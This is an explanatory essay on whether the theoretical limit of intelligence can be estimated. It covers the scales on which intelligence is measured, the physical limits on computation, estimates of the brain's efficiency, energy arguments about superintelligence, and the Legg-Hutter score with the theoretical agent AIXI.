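# Can the theoretical limit of intelligence be estimated, and is the estimate worth having?

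## What a limit on intelligence could mean

The limits of intelligence are the highest levels of reasoning, learning and problem-solving that a person, a machine or any other system could reach. The subject spans physics, computer science, psychology and artificial intelligence (AI) forecasting, and none of these fields has an agreed answer. In the late 1990s the International Mathematical Union invited mathematicians to name great problems for the coming century. The American mathematician Steve Smale replied with 18 in *Mathematical Problems for the Next Century* (1998), the last of which is "What are the limits of intelligence, both artificial and human?"

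Smale preferred problems with a precise statement and, ideally, a yes-or-no answer, such as the Riemann hypothesis, the first on his list. His last problem differs because it first requires a mathematical model of intelligence. He expected to need several models, just as physicists use classical mechanics, quantum mechanics and relativity for different purposes. He thought a good model would handle approximate inputs and rounding errors, allow for randomness, account for the amount of computation required, and include learning and continual interaction with an environment. Smale doubted that Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which proves that formal systems of arithmetic leave some statements undecided, could establish the limits of any kind of intelligence. The physicist Roger Penrose had used the theorem to argue that machines have limits.

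### Four scales

An answer to Smale's question has to be a level on some scale, and the familiar scales give very different answers.

The intelligence quotient, or IQ, cannot express a limit on intelligence. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) describes the "Q" as a historical relic, from when the score was the ratio of a child's mental age to actual age. Psychologists now convert raw test results so that the population has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, which makes an IQ a rank. A person with an IQ of 115, for example, did better than about 84 per cent of people. An IQ of 1,000 would lie 60 standard deviations above the mean, where the normal curve predicts roughly one person in 10<sup>784</sup>. Among eight billion people, the top rank corresponds to an IQ of about 195, so a higher score would not correspond to any rank. Norming the test on machines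 instead would not help much because, as the 2011 paper points out, it is unclear which machines to average over.

Describing one system as "ten times as intelligent" as another requires a ratio scale, which has a true zero and a constant unit. Kelvin is a ratio scale for temperature, but Celsius is not, because its zero is arbitrary. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) checks whether ability could have such a scale. Its test grades each item by its theoretical complexity in bits, calculated with a language model as the reference machine. On a ratio scale, changing the reference machine should alter only the unit. The abilities of twelve language models, measured with three reference machines, correlated at 0.985 or higher between machines, and lines fitted between the machines' measurements missed the origin by at most 7 bits, a gap compatible with zero. This is encouraging, but it rests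 on only twelve models and was a side check, not one of the paper's research questions. Even a sound ratio scale would establish a zero but not an upper limit, just as the Kelvin scale has an absolute zero but no defined highest temperature.

AI developers mostly rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored by the share a system solves. The test's designer sets the maximum difficulty, so once a system solves every task, a better successor can only match its score of 100 per cent. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes measuring progress in general intelligence above the human level with any finite benchmark as an unsolved problem.

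A measure of performance can have a maximum on one scale and be infinite on another. A system that gets 99 per cent of its tasks right fails about once in a hundred tasks, and one that gets 99.9 per cent right fails about once in a thousand. At 100 per cent the interval between failures is infinite. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord uses these two measures in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) to show that a system's curve can rise to infinity on one scale while the same system reaches full marks on the other. The AI evaluation organisation METR measures a system's ability by its time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Ord thinks this horizon behaves somewhat like an interval between failures. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer work that METR tests, but the system might still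 lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and another system might handle much harder problems with less computation.

Logarithmic scales cause a milder problem. A chess player's Elo rating is a logarithm of an underlying strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo and therefore exponentially in odds, and Ord sees no clear reason to prefer either description. But taking a logarithm cannot create or remove a ceiling, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without end also grows without end. Converting an interval between failures into a percentage does create a ceiling. Anyone who claims that AI is close to or far from a limit has therefore already chosen a scale, often without saying so.

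Forecasters can avoid the problem by measuring a system's inputs. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three yearly factors: 1.5 for computation per dollar, 2.5 for investment in hardware, and 3 for algorithms, which means that reaching the same performance takes a third of the computation a year later. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. A decade at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. All three factors are uncertain, and one estimate they cite for algorithms is 6.

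Effective compute is an input, however, and nobody knows how much ability a given increase in it would add. Each tenfold increase might add a constant amount of ability, or ability might grow in proportion to effective compute. Adding computation to brute-force search fails in almost every serious domain, including chess, and the large gains there came from better ways to search. Ord adds that even unlimited effective compute might leave a system weak in fields where nobody has a clear way to grade its output, since much recent progress has come from training on answers that a program can check.

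The remaining scale comes from theory. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2007. An agent's Legg-Hutter score is its average reward over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more. The score doesn't depend on a human population or a finite list of questions, and a mathematically defined agent called AIXI attains the highest possible value. But no computer can run AIXI exactly or calculate the score. The average also covers countless environments that have little to do with the real world. Genewein and colleagues consider restricting it to tasks of present and future human interest, but a strict restriction would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal.

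### Upper bound, ceiling and headroom

On any scale, it is easy to confuse an upper bound, the ceiling and the headroom. Suppose a quiz has 100 yes-or-no questions, and 20 of them ask how a fair coin will land tomorrow. An upper bound is a value that the best possible performance provably does not exceed, and 100 is one because nobody can score more than that. The ceiling is the highest level that any method can reach. Here it is an average of 90, because the best method answers all 80 ordinary questions correctly and guesses half of the coin tosses. The headroom is the distance from the level of the best human contestants to the ceiling, so if they average 72, it is 18 points. Using the upper bound in place of the ceiling would overstate the headroom as 28 points.

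The analyst may not know which questions, if any, depend on coins. A machine's performance can then provide a lower bound on the ceiling. If the machine averages 85 over many rounds, the ceiling cannot be much below 85, so the analyst can place it between about 85 and 100. Most real attempts to estimate a limit have this form, where a proof gives the upper bound, an observation gives the lower bound, and the limit lies somewhere between them. An upper bound can also be correct but worthless, as 1,000 would be for the quiz. Genewein and colleagues make a related point about AI, writing that the fundamental limits may leave "quite some slack" compared with the practical ones.

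### Where growth could stop

People who discuss the future of AI usually use thresholds set by human performance and seldom name a level on any of these scales. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, is not an ASI because it is superhuman in only one domain.

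Genewein and colleagues make the higher threshold more concrete. An ASI should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and should do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because people grow more capable as their tools improve. With no cut-off, the experts could in principle build an ASI first and have it solve the problem. Both thresholds are milestones, not limits. The ceiling could lie between them, in which case nobody will ever build an ASI, or far above both.

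The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic reason to expect a quick passage from one to the other. In 1965 he imagined a machine that far surpasses humans at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could in turn design a better one. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, and the term now covers any rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI systems improving their successors. Ord notes that several recent models of the process track how efficiently AI does the work of a human researcher. Strictly, these models describe an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, which could happen without any machine becoming cleverer than a person.

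Hardly anyone expects such growth to continue forever. Ord distinguishes six limits at which it might level off, some much higher than others.

A limit on intelligence could mean a limit on what even an optimal reasoner can do. Such a reasoner would still have to run experiments to learn about the world, and it could lose a game that was lopsided enough from the start, as a flawless chess player might after giving away a queen and both rooks. It could also mean a limit on intelligence per unit of resource. A civilisation in this solar system that reached this limit, with the best possible hardware and algorithms, would still have only one star to draw on, out of some 200 billion in the galaxy, and expansion beyond it is slow. A mind that used a whole galaxy might be more intelligent than one that used a star, but it would be a very long time before anyone could build it.

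Other limits apply only to a particular technology. The best possible silicon chip may compute far less than physics allows with the same resources, and the best neural network may perform far worse than the best possible program on the same hardware. Training data can also be a limit, because much of what people know is never put into words. A surgeon's feel for tissue, for example, is hard to learn from text, and an otherwise very intelligent system might never acquire it.

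Growth may also stall before any of this because of some weakness in the system that began it. For example, Ord describes an agent that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions) while the model stays the same. He expects some improvement at first and then very little.

These differences matter because engineers can move some ceilings and not others. A limit of silicon holds only until somebody makes a better kind of chip, and missing data may be found, but the limits of intelligence itself would apply to every system at any date. Ord complains that discussions of an intelligence explosion sometimes tacitly assume it would reach those final limits, and then treat the outcome as omniscient or perfectly rational. An explosion that stopped at a lower ceiling would produce something less than that, and explosions with different starting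 points might end at different levels.

### From physics to a forecast

To turn physical law into a statement about future AI, an analyst needs four inferences:

1. From physical resources to computation: how many operations a given amount of energy, matter and time allows.
2. From computation to reasoning: how well the best possible program could think with that many operations.
3. From reasoning to performance: how much good thinking achieves on a real task, where information is missing and experiments take time. A perfect biologist still has to wait for the cells to grow.
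4. From performance to a forecast: how fast systems will approach the ceiling, and when the approach will begin to slow.

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 1,000-fold error in the estimate of the total available changes when growth runs out by only three years. The inferences about reasoning and performance are less certain, because no one has a reliable way to convert operations into ability. An error there could make the difference between a limit slightly above the best human experts and one far beyond them.

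Genewein and colleagues reach a similar view from their own list of fundamental limits, which includes the speed of light and the halting problem (no program can decide for every program whether it will ever finish). They regard many of these limits as well understood, but the list does not readily show whether an ASI could cure ageing or simulate a complete human brain. They conclude that nobody can reliably forecast today where the capability ceiling will lie.

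## Physical limits on computation

A computer is a physical object, so the laws of physics set a minimum on the energy it needs and limit how fast it can run and how much it can store. Physicists understand these limits well, so the inference from physical resources to computation is the firmest of the four.

### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy a computer must spend to erase a bit. Erasing a bit means resetting it to 0 whether it held 0 or 1, so the memory no longer shows which value it had. But the microscopic laws of physics never merge two different states into one, so a record of the old value must remain somewhere. If it remains in another readable bit, the computer has only moved the information. Otherwise it ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat.

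The minimum energy needed to erase a bit follows from entropy, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements a system could be in. Going from two equally likely states to one lowers the memory's entropy by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin. The surroundings must gain at least as much entropy, which at temperature *T* takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy. At room temperature (300 kelvin) this is 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> erasures a second at this minimum.

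Landauer's limit applies only to steps that lose information, such as erasing. In the 1950s John von Neumann speculated that every logical operation must give off *kT* ln 2 of heat, but a step such as NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, can be undone and need not give off any. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that reversible steps are enough for any computation. Seth Lloyd reviews this history in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) and notes that engineers have built reversible circuits that waste considerably less energy than conventional ones. A real computer still has to erase its errors, though, which gives off heat.

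### The limit on speed

Energy also limits speed. When a bit flips, the computer moves into a state that a measurement can reliably distinguish from the previous one. *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (Margolus and Levitin, 1998) proves that this change takes at least πħ/(2*E*) seconds, where *E* is the system's average energy above its lowest possible energy and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 1.05 × 10<sup>−34</sup> joule-seconds. The system can therefore make at most 2*E*/(πħ) changes a second.

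The proof starts from the fact that a quantum state is a combination of components with definite energies *E<sub>n</sub>*, in proportions *p<sub>n</sub>*, each oscillating at a rate proportional to its energy. The two parts of the overlap between the original state and the state *t* seconds later are the sum of *p<sub>n</sub>* cos(*E<sub>n</sub>t*/ħ) and, apart from its sign, the sum of *p<sub>n</sub>* sin(*E<sub>n</sub>t*/ħ). The states are fully distinguishable only when both sums are zero. For any *x* of zero or more, cos *x* is at least 1 − (2/π)(*x* + sin *x*). Substituting *E<sub>n</sub>t*/ħ for *x* and averaging over the components turns the cosine and sine terms into these sums. Since both are zero, this leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 2*Et*/πħ, where *E* is the average energy, so *t* must be at least πħ/2*E*.

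Only a system that flips back and forth between two states can reach this rate. A system that runs through a long sequence of different states can go at most half as fast, so an extra joule adds no more than about 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> operations a second. Adding processors without adding energy doesn't raise the total rate because, as Lloyd points out, if a hundred logic gates share the energy that one gate had, each runs at a hundredth of the speed.

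Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in 1962. In its usual form, it allows a mass *m* to process *mc*<sup>2</sup>/*h* bits a second, where *h* is Planck's constant. That is about 1.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> bits a second for each kilogram. The limit is exactly a quarter of what the Margolus-Levitin formula gives for the same mass. Bremermann relied on the uncertainty relation between energy and time, which critics say he misread. *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review, describes the validity of his treatment as largely disputed.

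The later theorem is sound, but using it as a speed limit for computers requires an extra assumption. It sets the minimum time a system needs to reach a state distinguishable from its current one, and many physicists took this as the minimum time for one step of a computation. In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, Jordan (2017) constructed theoretical systems whose ratio of clock speed to energy grows without limit as the number of steps increases. He concluded that a speed limit also requires limits on how densely a system can store information and how fast it can send that information. Physicists still use the formula, and *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) restates it as a limit on the total number of operations.

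### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd applied these results to a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If it could use all of its mass as energy, *E* would be *mc*<sup>2</sup>, or 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules, and the computer could perform 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second.

A computer's memory is also finite. Jacob Bekenstein found a general limit in 1981 by considering an object that falls into a black hole. The object's entropy disappears from view, while the hole's surface area, which measures the hole's own entropy, grows by an amount that depends on the object's energy and size. If the object had held more entropy than the hole gained, total entropy would have fallen, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. A sphere of radius *R* and energy *E* can therefore store at most 2π*ER*/(ħ*c* ln 2) bits.

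For Lloyd's computer, the Bekenstein bound is about 10<sup>42</sup> bits. Lloyd's estimate, which treats the computer as a litre of hot radiation, is only 2.1 × 10<sup>31</sup> bits. The bound is correct but about a hundred billion times higher than Lloyd's estimate. Only a black hole would reach the bound for its mass and size, and a one-kilogram black hole is so small that it would hold only about 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> bits.

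Nobody expects to build Lloyd's one-litre computer. Its memory would be a plasma at more than half a billion degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. It would have to make fewer than one error in ten billion operations, because otherwise error correction would produce heat faster than the computer could radiate it. Even then, about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts would have to flow through it, slightly more than the Sun's total output.

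Lloyd therefore made a second estimate for ordinary matter. A kilogram contains about 10<sup>25</sup> atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit, and ordinary electromagnetic forces flipped each bit 10<sup>15</sup> times a second, the total would be 10<sup>40</sup> operations a second. Ruling out computers that would explode thus lowers the limit by a factor of more than ten billion, but it is still far beyond any existing machine.

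### The limit for silicon

The limit for silicon is much closer. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimated how efficient chips of the present kind could become. Its reference point was Nvidia's H100, then a leading AI chip, which performs about 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per joule on 16-bit numbers. Each operation uses about 250 million times Landauer's minimum energy for erasing one bit.

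A chip spends most of its energy on switching transistors and charging the wires between them. Ho and colleagues estimated that the minimum practical energy for one switch is between 3 × 10<sup>−20</sup> and 10<sup>−18</sup> joules. This is about 10 to 350 times Landauer's minimum, mainly because a bit has to withstand thermal noise. They assumed that the simplest useful arithmetic, on 4-bit numbers, needs between 30 and 3,000 switches, and that each switch also charges at least one wire. The energy needed to charge a wire depends on its length, its capacitance and the square of the voltage, and they allowed for improvement in all three.

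They then repeatedly drew random values from these ranges. The central estimate was 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> 4-bit operations per joule, with a typical error of a factor of five either way. If a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, this leaves room for a 207-fold improvement on the H100. The energy efficiency of AI chips has doubled about every 2.7 years, so at that pace the improvement would take about 21 years.

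Newer chips can be compared directly with the estimated limit because they support 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia rates its Blackwell Ultra, a 2025 chip, at 15 × 10<sup>15</sup> such operations a second using up to 1,400 watts, or about 1.1 × 10<sup>13</sup> per joule. The estimated limit is about 440 times higher. The gap has not grown since 2023, but it looks larger because real chips save less energy when they go from 16 bits to 4 than Ho and colleagues assumed.

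The paper calls its analysis a first pass, and it covers only one technology. It leaves out reversible circuits, analogue and optical computing, and designs that compute inside the memory, any of which might do better.

### How much the brain computes

Nobody knows how many operations a computer would need to match the brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways to estimate the number. One counts the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it does. Another starts from a part that engineers can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. A third combines the brain's energy budget with Landauer's limit to get an upper bound.

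Carlsmith measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. He considered 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP a second plausible. He thought 10<sup>15</sup> would more likely than not be enough, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10<sup>21</sup> below 10 per cent. These figures estimate what would suffice, and the most efficient program might need far less because it would not have to work as the brain does.

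If the brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second on 20 watts, it gets 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per joule, about 35 times as many as the H100. The silicon limit would then be about 6 times the brain's efficiency for 16-bit operations and about 90 times for 4-bit ones. If the brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second, its efficiency would exceed the silicon limit at either precision.

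Landauer's limit seems to allow computation far more efficient than the brain's. If each FLOP required between 30 and 3,000 erasures, a machine operating at the limit could do the brain's work, at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second, on at most about 9 milliwatts, less than a two-thousandth of the brain's power.

In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, Jacob Cannell argues that the brain is close to the physical limit for a machine of its kind. He disputes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimate that the brain is about a million times less energy-efficient than thermodynamics allows. According to Cannell, that estimate treats a synapse, the connection between two neurons, as a simple switch, whereas he regards it as an analogue device that multiplies and adds, which takes far more energy. He also argues that erasing a bit reliably takes about 50 times Landauer's minimum energy,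 and that brains and chips consist mostly of wiring, where each short segment has its own minimum energy requirement.

Cannell cares about the brain's energy efficiency because it affects how far and how fast AI could surpass human intelligence. If the brain uses a million times more energy than physics requires, machines that match it could soon go far beyond it on the same power. If it wastes little, Cannell expects less room for improvement above the human level and slower progress once machines reach it.

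The main reply to Cannell, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, calls his thermodynamic analysis flawed. Critics rejected his factor of 50 for reliability, which he defended by citing Landauer and several later physicists. Another objection was that neurons pump large numbers of ions and signalling molecules in and out, apparently thousands of times more than the signal requires. Cannell also sets reversible computing aside because hardly anyone is developing it, so his limit applies to dissipative wiring at body temperature, not to physics in general. Within those terms, the estimate for silicon gives him some support, since it puts the best conventional chip at only 6 to 90 times better than a brain that does 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second.

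Other critics accepted Cannell's physics but denied that it matters. They argued that a brain has to suit a body that must feed, cool and carry it, whereas a machine could fill a factory. One commenter noted that spending $2,000 a year on electricity for each human-level system would be trivial. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that buys a steady 2.3 kilowatts, enough to power more than 100 brains. Cannell largely agrees on the economics. He expects the first human-level systems to be about 100 times less energy-efficient than the brain but still far cheaper than human workers.

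### Whether energy rules out superintelligence

Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan take the opposite view in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023). They argue that a superintelligence would have to outdo a large population, because human achievements come from societies rather than single brains, and that it would be orders of magnitude less energy-efficient than those brains. Multiplying these two factors gives an enormous demand for power, which they estimate with their "Erasi equation". An earlier version, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, claimed that energy use "will prevent" such a system. The published version makes the milder claim that superintelligence is "highly unlikely in the foreseeable future based on current computer architectures".

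Their result depends on how much computation they think it takes to match a brain. They took their benchmark from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate brain tissue in biological detail, and found that simulating a single brain would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year. But a machine doesn't need to reproduce the biology of neurons to think as well as a person.

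The table repeats the calculation for 30,000 brains, using Carlsmith's figures. That number is in line with the threshold of tens of thousands of experts that Genewein and colleagues set for ASI. The calculation assumes 16-bit arithmetic at a chip's full rated speed and leaves out cooling and other equipment.

| FLOP a second per brain | One brain, H100 | 30,000 brains, H100 | 30,000 brains, silicon limit |
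|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>15</sup> (Carlsmith: probably enough) | 700 watts | 21 megawatts | 0.1 megawatts |
| 10<sup>17</sup> (top of his plausible range) | 70 kilowatts | 2.1 gigawatts | 10 megawatts |
| 10<sup>21</sup> (under 10 per cent chance of needing more) | 700 megawatts | 21 terawatts | 100 gigawatts |

At 10<sup>15</sup>, a single H100 has the computing speed of one brain, and 30,000 of them need as much power as a small town. At 10<sup>17</sup>, matching 30,000 brains takes the output of two large power stations, which is expensive but possible. The argument succeeds for present chips only in the last row, where the 21 terawatts required is roughly the world's entire energy consumption. Even there, the best possible silicon would reduce the demand to a level that a large country could supply.

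Adding up brains may also overstate the need. Thirty thousand experts each had to learn to read, and much of what they know is the same, whereas a machine can learn something once and copy the result. Power is also a small part of the cost for now. Ho and colleagues calculated that five years of electricity for an H100 chip cost about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's price.

Training strengthens the energy argument somewhat, since the table counts only the energy needed to run a finished system. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that used a billion times more computation in training than it needs to classify one picture. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, note that brains learn and adapt over a lifetime using orders of magnitude less energy than AI systems. A brain running at 20 watts uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours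 in thirty years. However, developers can spread the energy used in training over every copy of a system, so an energy-intensive training run delays a superintelligence without making one impossible.

### From operations to ability

None of these bounds measures how intelligent a computer could be, because they count operations regardless of what the operations achieve. Lloyd used his formulas to calculate that two heavy nuclei colliding in a particle accelerator perform about 10,000 operations on 10,000 bits. The collision is a computation in the physicist's sense, but nobody would call it intelligent. Carlsmith's figure of 10<sup>15</sup> likewise applies only if somebody has written or trained the right software. A computer with the wrong software could run at the same speed and accomplish nothing.

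A bound on operations limits performance when a task is known to require a minimum number of them. Bremermann calculated that a computer the size of the Earth, running for the age of the Earth, could process about 10<sup>93</sup> bits. A circuit with 309 on-off inputs has more possible input combinations than that, so no such computer could test them all. But this rules out only exhaustive testing, and an engineer may be able to prove the circuit correct from its design. Bremermann drew the same lesson for hard problems in general: "We must look for quality, for refinements, for tricks".

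Without a known minimum for the computation that a given level of ability requires, the physical figures support almost any conclusion. Lloyd's ordinary-matter computer would perform 10<sup>25</sup> times as many operations a second as Carlsmith estimates for the brain, but physics does not determine how ability grows with operations. If each tenfold increase adds a constant amount of ability, the computer would be 25 steps of unknown size above a person. If ability grows in proportion to operations, it would be 10<sup>25</sup> times as able.

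In *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, Fagan (2026) claims to connect physics and intelligence directly. Fagan extends Landauer's principle from heat to other conserved quantities and defines intelligence as the goal-directed work a system achieves per unit of information it irreversibly processes. This is a measure of efficiency, like kilometres per litre, so it cannot show how much a system will achieve. It also gives odd results, because Fagan counts the later physical changes an agent causes, including a large automated action triggered by a single flipped bit. The person who presses the button at a demolition site might therefore score higher than the engineer who planned the explosion. Fagan restricts the count to effects that serve the agent's goal, but the analyst has to supply the goal. The extended principle gives the minimum physical resources needed to process information,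 but the useful work that information yields must be measured in each system.

In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) give a formula relating resources to capability. In their model, each gain in capability is roughly proportional to *C*<sup>α</sup>*D*<sup>β</sup>η<sup>γ</sup>, where *C* is computation, *D* is data and η is the efficiency of the algorithms. They assume this form, and the exponents have to come from measurements of AI systems. Landauer's limit enters the model only as a cap on resources.

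Some of the paper's theorems envisage capability growing to infinity, which is impossible on the paper's standard scale. That scale measures how far a system's errors on a chosen set of benchmarks have fallen towards the lowest possible level. Like any benchmark score, it has a maximum that does not come from physics.

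## The best possible agent in theory

The Legg-Hutter score and AIXI together give a formal answer to how intelligent anything could be if hardware set no limit on computation. Legg and Hutter set out this answer in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They compared definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, settled on their own, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned it into an equation.

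### The Legg-Hutter score

In this model, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one example, someone repeatedly tosses two coins, and a player who correctly guesses the number of heads keeps the coins. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player notices and changes the guess.

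The score adds up an agent's results over all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈*E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> *V*(π, μ)

- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the Legg-Hutter score.
- π is the agent, or strictly its policy: a rule that gives an action for every possible history.
- μ is an environment, and Σ adds up the results over *E*, the set of all environments that a program can simulate. They may involve chance, as long as a program can calculate the probabilities.
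- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *K*(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine.

A string of a trillion zeros has a low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program can print it, whereas a record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Each additional bit in an environment's shortest description halves the environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment has a weight of about a millionth. The weights add up to at most 1, which keeps the score between 0 and 1.

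Some weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments cannot all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter chose a weighting that expresses Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. The expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 also fits and gives 58.

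The score favours breadth. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, would earn high rewards at chess and very low ones elsewhere. Legg and Hutter expect it to score below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards after which observations.

### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, chooses each action in four steps:

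1. It takes every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world and gives each a starting probability in proportion to 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup>.
2. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, so hypotheses that predicted the history well gain and those that predicted it badly lose.
3. For each possible action, it works out everything that could follow, including its own best later actions, and averages the total reward over the hypotheses.
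4. It takes the action with the highest average, receives the next observation and reward, and starts again from step 2.

Suppose the agent has ten pulls on a machine with two levers. The left lever always pays 0.05. The right lever pays either 0.1 every time or nothing at all, and the program for a machine with a dead right lever is two bits shorter. If these are the only hypotheses left, the right lever has an 80 per cent chance of being dead. Ten pulls on the left would earn 0.5. If the agent tries the right lever first, it has a 20 per cent chance of earning 1.0 in total and an 80 per cent chance of earning 0.45 from nine pulls on the left, for an average of 0.56. AIXI therefore tries the right lever, although a single pull on it earns only 0.02 on average. Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI needs no separate rule for exploring. It explores when it expects the information to increase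 its total reward, and stops once it is sure enough.

The score averages rewards with the same weights that AIXI starts from, and AIXI chooses its actions to maximise that average, so no agent can score higher. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that they derived the score from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had designed around AIXI. Whether AIXI is also the most intelligent agent possible depends on how well the score defines intelligence.

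The agent with the highest average score won't always get the best result. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each, "Yes or no?" The player keeps the note after a yes and loses it after a no. Any intelligent player will be saying yes by the thirteenth note, but the man plans to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

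### A limit on how much there is to learn

The theory's strongest result is about prediction. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that works like the first two steps of AIXI but only reads a sequence of bits and gives probabilities for the next one. He first bounded its errors 14 years later, according to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*.

The bound compares Solomonoff's predictor with an ideal one that knows the true probabilities. The error at each bit is the squared difference between the probabilities the two predictors give to a 0. This error is averaged over the sequences the source might produce, then summed over all time. In the form given in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, the total is at most (ln 2 / 2) *K*(μ), where μ is now the source of the bits.

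For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total is therefore less than 347, however long the sequence is. A probability that is wrong by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so on average the predictor can be wrong by that much or more on at most about 35,000 bits.

The proof is short. The true source is one of the predictor's hypotheses and has a weight of about 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup>, so the predictor gives every sequence at least that fraction of its true probability. The predictor's total disadvantage, measured in natural logarithms of probability, is therefore at most *K*(μ) ln 2. An error of size *d* in a single prediction adds at least 2*d*<sup>2</sup> to this disadvantage, so the squared errors add up to at most half of *K*(μ) ln 2.

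The theorem requires a source whose probabilities a program can calculate, and a predictor with unlimited computation. Some versions, including the one in *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors*, add a constant that doesn't depend on the source, so the figure of 347 is not exact. The bound doesn't make chance events predictable. If the source is a fair coin, the predictor learns to assign heads a probability of 50 per cent and still guesses wrong half the time. The theorem doesn't specify when the errors will occur, and one could come at the worst possible moment. Nobody knows how many bits it would take to describe the real world.

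An agent that acts has the further difficulty of seeing only the results of what it does. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the course of action it follows, but generally not those of alternatives it never tries.

### What a computer could manage

No computer can run AIXI because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. For some uncomputable quantities, a program can still revise its guess until it settles on the right value, although nobody can tell when it has done so. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that no program can find AIXI's choices even in this way, but that one can find the choices of an agent whose expected reward is within any chosen margin of AIXI's.

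Ordinary programs can also get as close as one likes to AIXI's score. Leike and Hutter use a version of the score in which later rewards count for less and less, so a program could store AIXI's moves for the first *k* steps in a table, do anything after that, and lose almost nothing if *k* is large enough. AIXI's score is therefore the exact ceiling for computable agents too, although none reaches it. But nobody has a general way to fill in the table. With ten possible observations at each step, a table for 40 steps would need at least 10<sup>39</sup> entries, far more than the 2.1 × 10<sup>31</sup> bits that Lloyd's one-kilogram computer could store.

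Some variants of AIXI are computable. Hutter's AIXI*tl*, described in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, considers only programs up to length *l* that run for at most time *t*. Another variant uses a "speed prior", which gives less weight to programs that take a long time to run. Both remain impractical. Each additional bit of length doubles the number of possible programs, and Genewein and colleagues note that the computation brute-force versions need grows very rapidly for steady gains in intelligence.

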